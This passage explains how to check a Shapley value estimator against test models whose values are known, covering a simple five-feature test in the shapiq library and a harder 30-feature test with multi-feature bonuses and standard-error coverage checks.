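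A final check is to run the same code on a model with known Shapley values, using as many features and as large a budget as in the real problem. The Python library shapiq includes a simple test of this kind with five features. Each feature adds 0.2, and two of them together add another 1, so those two have Shapley values of 0.7 and the other three have values of 0.2. This test would miss most weighting errors, because any weighting that gives a coalition and its complement the same weight splits a two-feature bonus correctly.

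A harder test uses a model in which each of 30 features has its own effect and several bonuses each require three to five features. The Shapley value of a feature is its own effect plus an equal share of every bonus that requires it. About 95% of the estimates should be within two standard errors of these values. If far fewer are, the standard errors are too small or the method has a systematic error.
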